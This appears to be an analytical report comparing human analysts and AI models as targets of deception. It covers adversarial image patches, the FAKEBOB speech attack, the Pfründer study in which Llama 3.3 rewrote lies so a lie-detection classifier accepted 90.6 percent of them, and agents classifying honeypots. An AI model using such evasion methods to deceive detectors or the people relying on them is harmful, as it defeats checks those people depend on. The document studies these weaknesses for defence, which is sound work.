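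Computed attacks on speech have also become more practical. Zhang and colleagues cite FAKEBOB, a 2021 attack that needs only the target system's answers. It succeeded 34 to 68 percent of the time on systems other than the one used to develop it, and 70 to 100 percent when played through the air. However, many over-the-air tests place the loudspeaker next to the microphone in a quiet room.

RAND's case is strongest where an ordinary trick, such as false radar echoes or a good dummy, can fool both software and analysts. During the First World War, the Allies painted bold patterns on ships to make it harder for German submarine crews to judge the ships' heading. A deceiver who expects a person to look at the image gains little from a pattern that misleads only software.

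### The same altered pictures shown to people and models

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues used ten image classifiers to compute patterns that, when added to a picture, would make the software mistake a cat for a dog, or a spider for a snake. The patterns changed each colour value by about 13 percent of its range, which is easy to see on a screen. The team also had the software blur the pictures, as the eye does away from the centre of view, so that the patterns would rely on details people can see. The altered pictures fooled two other classifiers between 57 and 89 percent of the time.

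Thirty-eight people then saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds and pressed a button to say which of two things it showed. They made more mistakes on pictures with the pattern than on unaltered pictures or pictures with the pattern added upside down. The upside-down pattern made the picture just as messy, so messiness alone doesn't explain the errors. In another test, the picture showed neither of the two things, and people chose the one the pattern suggested more often than chance would predict. With unlimited time, people generally weren't fooled.

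Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report what appears to be the same experiment. They estimate that the pattern raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down version. When 50 other people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they were wrong about 13.5 percent of the altered pictures and 8.9 percent of the control pictures. They accept that the pattern may have covered details that people needed.

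An analyst who reviews 1,100 alarms in an eight-hour day has about 26 seconds for each, roughly 400 times as long as Elsayed's subjects had. So the results with unlimited time are the better guide to an analyst's work.

Veerabadran and colleagues also ran three experiments with much smaller changes to the pictures and no time limit, each with nearly 400 people recruited online. In one, people saw two versions of the same picture, such as one altered to make software classify it as a cat and another altered to make software classify it as a truck. They had to choose the version that looked more like a cat, even if the picture showed something else, such as an omelette. When the changes were less than 1 percent of the colour range, people chose the version the attack was designed to make them choose 52 percent of the time. A classifier that the team hadn't used to compute the changes chose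 it 85.3 percent of the time. Measured from the 50 percent expected from guessing, the effect on the classifier was about 18 times as large as the effect on people.

In a separate test with changes eight times as large, people seldom gave a picture the wrong label, so the small effect on them doesn't mean that they misread the pictures.

These experiments are unfair to the models in one respect. The researchers computed the changes on models and then tried them on people, so they tested how well attacks on machines transfer to humans. They couldn't compute changes for people in the same way, because no one can calculate gradients through a human brain. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that people with unlimited time may be highly vulnerable to computed changes, though not to those developed on this kind of model. None of the experiments included traditional decoys, which are designed to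 fool people.

The gap may also narrow as models change. Veerabadran and colleagues cite research in which classifiers trained on more pictures resisted attacks better. In their own experiments, people responded more strongly to image changes computed using a newer type of model, which relies more on shape and less on texture, as human vision does. If models process images more like people do, they may become harder to fool, but the attacks that still work on them may also work better on analysts.

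### Whether people can predict a model's errors

Analysts could protect a model better if they could tell by looking which scenes it would misread. Zhou and Firestone tested this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), using pictures that classifiers had mislabelled, including meaningless shapes that one classifier called a bagel or a pinwheel. In the first of eight experiments, 200 people chose between the software's label and a random one. They picked the software's label 74 percent of the time, where guessing would have given 50 percent. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to machine errors.

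Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and found much weaker agreement between people and the software. In an experiment with 48 possible labels, Zhou and Firestone had reported that 88 percent of people agreed with the software more often than chance. But they counted anyone who matched the software on just two of the 48 pictures, a standard that 45 percent of blindfolded people would have met. On average, people matched the software on 10 percent of the pictures, compared with 2 percent for guessing.

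Dujmović and colleagues then offered people four labels that all fitted a picture's obvious features. For a glowing orange curve, the choices were volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp. People chose the software's label 28.5 percent of the time, barely better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. An agency therefore shouldn't rely on its analysts to foresee what will fool a detector, even if they would recognise most of its errors afterwards.

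### Lies in writing

People lose much of their advantage over models when they have to judge whether a statement is true. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 review of lie-detection experiments found that people averaged about 54 percent accuracy, when guessing would give 50. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, cite a recent analysis in which software trained to detect lies in text averaged 74.4 percent.

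Pfründer and colleagues then tested how well such software withstands a deliberate attack. They trained a classifier on short personal stories, some real and some invented, and it sorted new ones correctly 78 percent of the time. People and the language model Llama 3.3 rewrote statements to reverse the classification without changing the meaning. They had up to ten attempts per statement and saw the classifier's confidence after each one.

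| Attacker | Lies that passed as true | True statements that passed as lies |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% |

The classifier was the target in every case, so the table compares people and Llama as deceivers and doesn't show which is easier to deceive. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask people to judge whether the rewritten statements were true.

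Before the attack, the classifier judged all these statements correctly, with at least 80 percent confidence. Afterwards it was right less than half the time, worse than people's usual 54 percent. The comparison is biased against the classifier, because its attackers could see its score and try again, while the people in the older experiments mostly faced liars who had no such help.

Even when the team asked Llama only to paraphrase lies, the classifier accepted 35.4 percent of them as true. When the team asked it to make lies sound true, the classifier accepted 53.8 percent on the first attempt. A pipeline that translates or summarises statements before checking them for lies could therefore remove some of the signs its lie detector relies on.

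### Trained people and the historical record

Most of the people in these experiments were volunteers with no relevant training, and none was an intelligence analyst working on familiar material. Training can make a large difference. Zhang and colleagues note that a radar analyst can distinguish military vehicles that a layperson probably couldn't tell apart. But expertise doesn't always help, since professionals did no better than students at spotting rewritten program code.

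Some victims of military deception were trained to detect it. Barton Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969), a study of deception in war since 1914, found that armies that used deception usually achieved surprise. The record probably exaggerates how often deception worked, because a famous surprise attack leaves more evidence than a decoy that the enemy ignored. For example, if half of 200 deceptions worked, and historians learned of 90 percent of the successes but only 20 percent of the failures, they would count 90 successes and 20 failures, a success rate of 82 percent.

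Surprise can also have other causes, as in the Ukrainian attack near Lyptsi. A historical success rate for whole operations, which often combined several tricks over weeks or months, can't be compared with a classifier's error rate on single pictures.

### Teaching a model to be suspicious

Computer security offers a more controlled test. A honeypot is a decoy computer that imitates a real service to attract intruders. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites an experiment with 130 professional security testers. Those told there might be decoys made less progress and spent more effort, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys.

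Cordeiro and colleagues tested AI agents running on three open language models. The agents examined small networks and decided whether each service was real or a decoy. Some agents received only the results of their probes. Others also received a list of known signs of decoys, with an explanation of what they meant and a rule for classifying services.

| Result | Without instructions | With instructions |
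|---|---|---|
| Decoys recognised | 189 of 1,008 (19%) | 979 of 1,008 (97%) |
| Decoys of industrial equipment recognised | 11% | 97% |
| Real services called decoys | 7 of 142 (4.9%) | 1 of 142 (0.7%) |

Both groups had almost the same evidence, such as a login that accepted nonsensical passwords, but the agents without instructions usually failed to see what it meant. Instructions can therefore make models much more suspicious without retraining, at least of decoys whose signs someone has already listed. The instructions described the same types of decoy that the agents met in the test, so the 97 percent result is weak evidence about new types. General warnings may help much less, since the shopping agents told to be cautious still often recommended invented brands.

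The low false-alarm rate is less convincing than the recognition rate. It was measured on only one kind of real service, remote login, and the drop from seven false alarms to one could be due to chance. The test also included no real industrial equipment, so an agent that called all industrial equipment fake would have scored perfectly on that category.

How often a flagged device turns out to be real also depends on how common decoys are. Assume that the agent flags 97 percent of decoys and 0.7 percent of real devices everywhere. If 200 of 1,000 devices are decoys, it flags 194 of them and about six real devices. If only one device in 1,000 is a decoy, it flags about seven real devices for every decoy it finds.

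A deceiver can exploit this suspicion. If the defender's software dismisses any launcher that has visible seams and has left no tracks, a crew can paint seams on a real launcher and sweep away its tracks so that the software dismisses it as a dummy.

### When a model chooses what the analyst sees

Most deceivers face some combination of software and people. Suppose the model detects a share m of disguised launchers, and an analyst recognises a share a of those in the pictures he or she sees. If the analyst sees only what the model flags, the share of launchers that reach the report is

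m × a

If the model and the analyst both examine every picture, and a detection by either is enough, the share is

1 − (1 − m)(1 − a)

Both formulas assume that the model's errors and the analyst's errors are independent. The table applies them to two invented disguises.

| | Computed patch | Camouflage net |
|---|---|---|
| Detected by the model | 20% | 50% |
| Recognised by an analyst who sees the picture | 95% | 50% |
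| Reported if the model chooses the pictures | 19% | 25% |
| Reported if both examine every picture | 96% | 75% |

The patch is the better disguise if the model chooses which pictures analysts see, even though it would fool almost no analyst. The net is better if analysts examine every picture. An agency that introduces automatic triage can therefore make a conspicuous patch worth using, even if its analysts are as skilled as before. The 75 percent figure for the net is probably too high, because a well-placed net is likely to fool the model and the analyst in the same pictures.

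A decoy has to fool both the model and the analyst to enter a report. If a dummy fools the model 90 percent of the time and, independently, the analyst 30 percent of the time, it gets into the report 27 percent of the time. Automation bias would raise that figure.

### An experiment that would settle the comparison

A fair test would give the same satellite pictures to trained analysts experienced with that kind of imagery and to a current detector trained on it. Some pictures would show empty sites, and the rest would show undisguised launchers, launchers under ordinary nets, launchers with computed patterns, or dummies. The test would set the detector's threshold so that it raised as many false alarms on ordinary pictures as the analysts did. Otherwise, whichever raised the alarm more readily would seem harder to hide from.

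Two teams of deceivers with equal budgets would rehearse their disguises, one on a surrogate model and the other on analysts who took no part in the final test. The researchers would then try every disguise on both the detector and the analysts, which would correct the main bias of the picture experiments. They would record what each team needed to know and spend, and reuse the successful disguises at new sites to measure how reliably they worked again. They would also record how long each deception went unnoticed, then reveal it and measure how long the analysts and the detector took to recover.

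The test would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 20 percent from one of 30 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of disguised launchers in each group would have to be about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² ≈ 290

This treats every judgement as independent. Since one analyst would judge many pictures, the real number would be higher.

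The rarity of launchers is a harder problem. If only one picture in 10,000 contained a launcher, as in the earlier example, a test with 290 launchers would need 2.9 million pictures, which would take one analyst more than 2,600 working days at 1,100 a day. The researchers would have to show launchers much more often than analysts see them in real work. People who expect a target in every tenth picture probably look more carefully than people who haven't seen one for weeks. A second round that showed analysts only the detector's alarms would be more realistic, because about one in twelve of those alarms is real even on an ordinary day.
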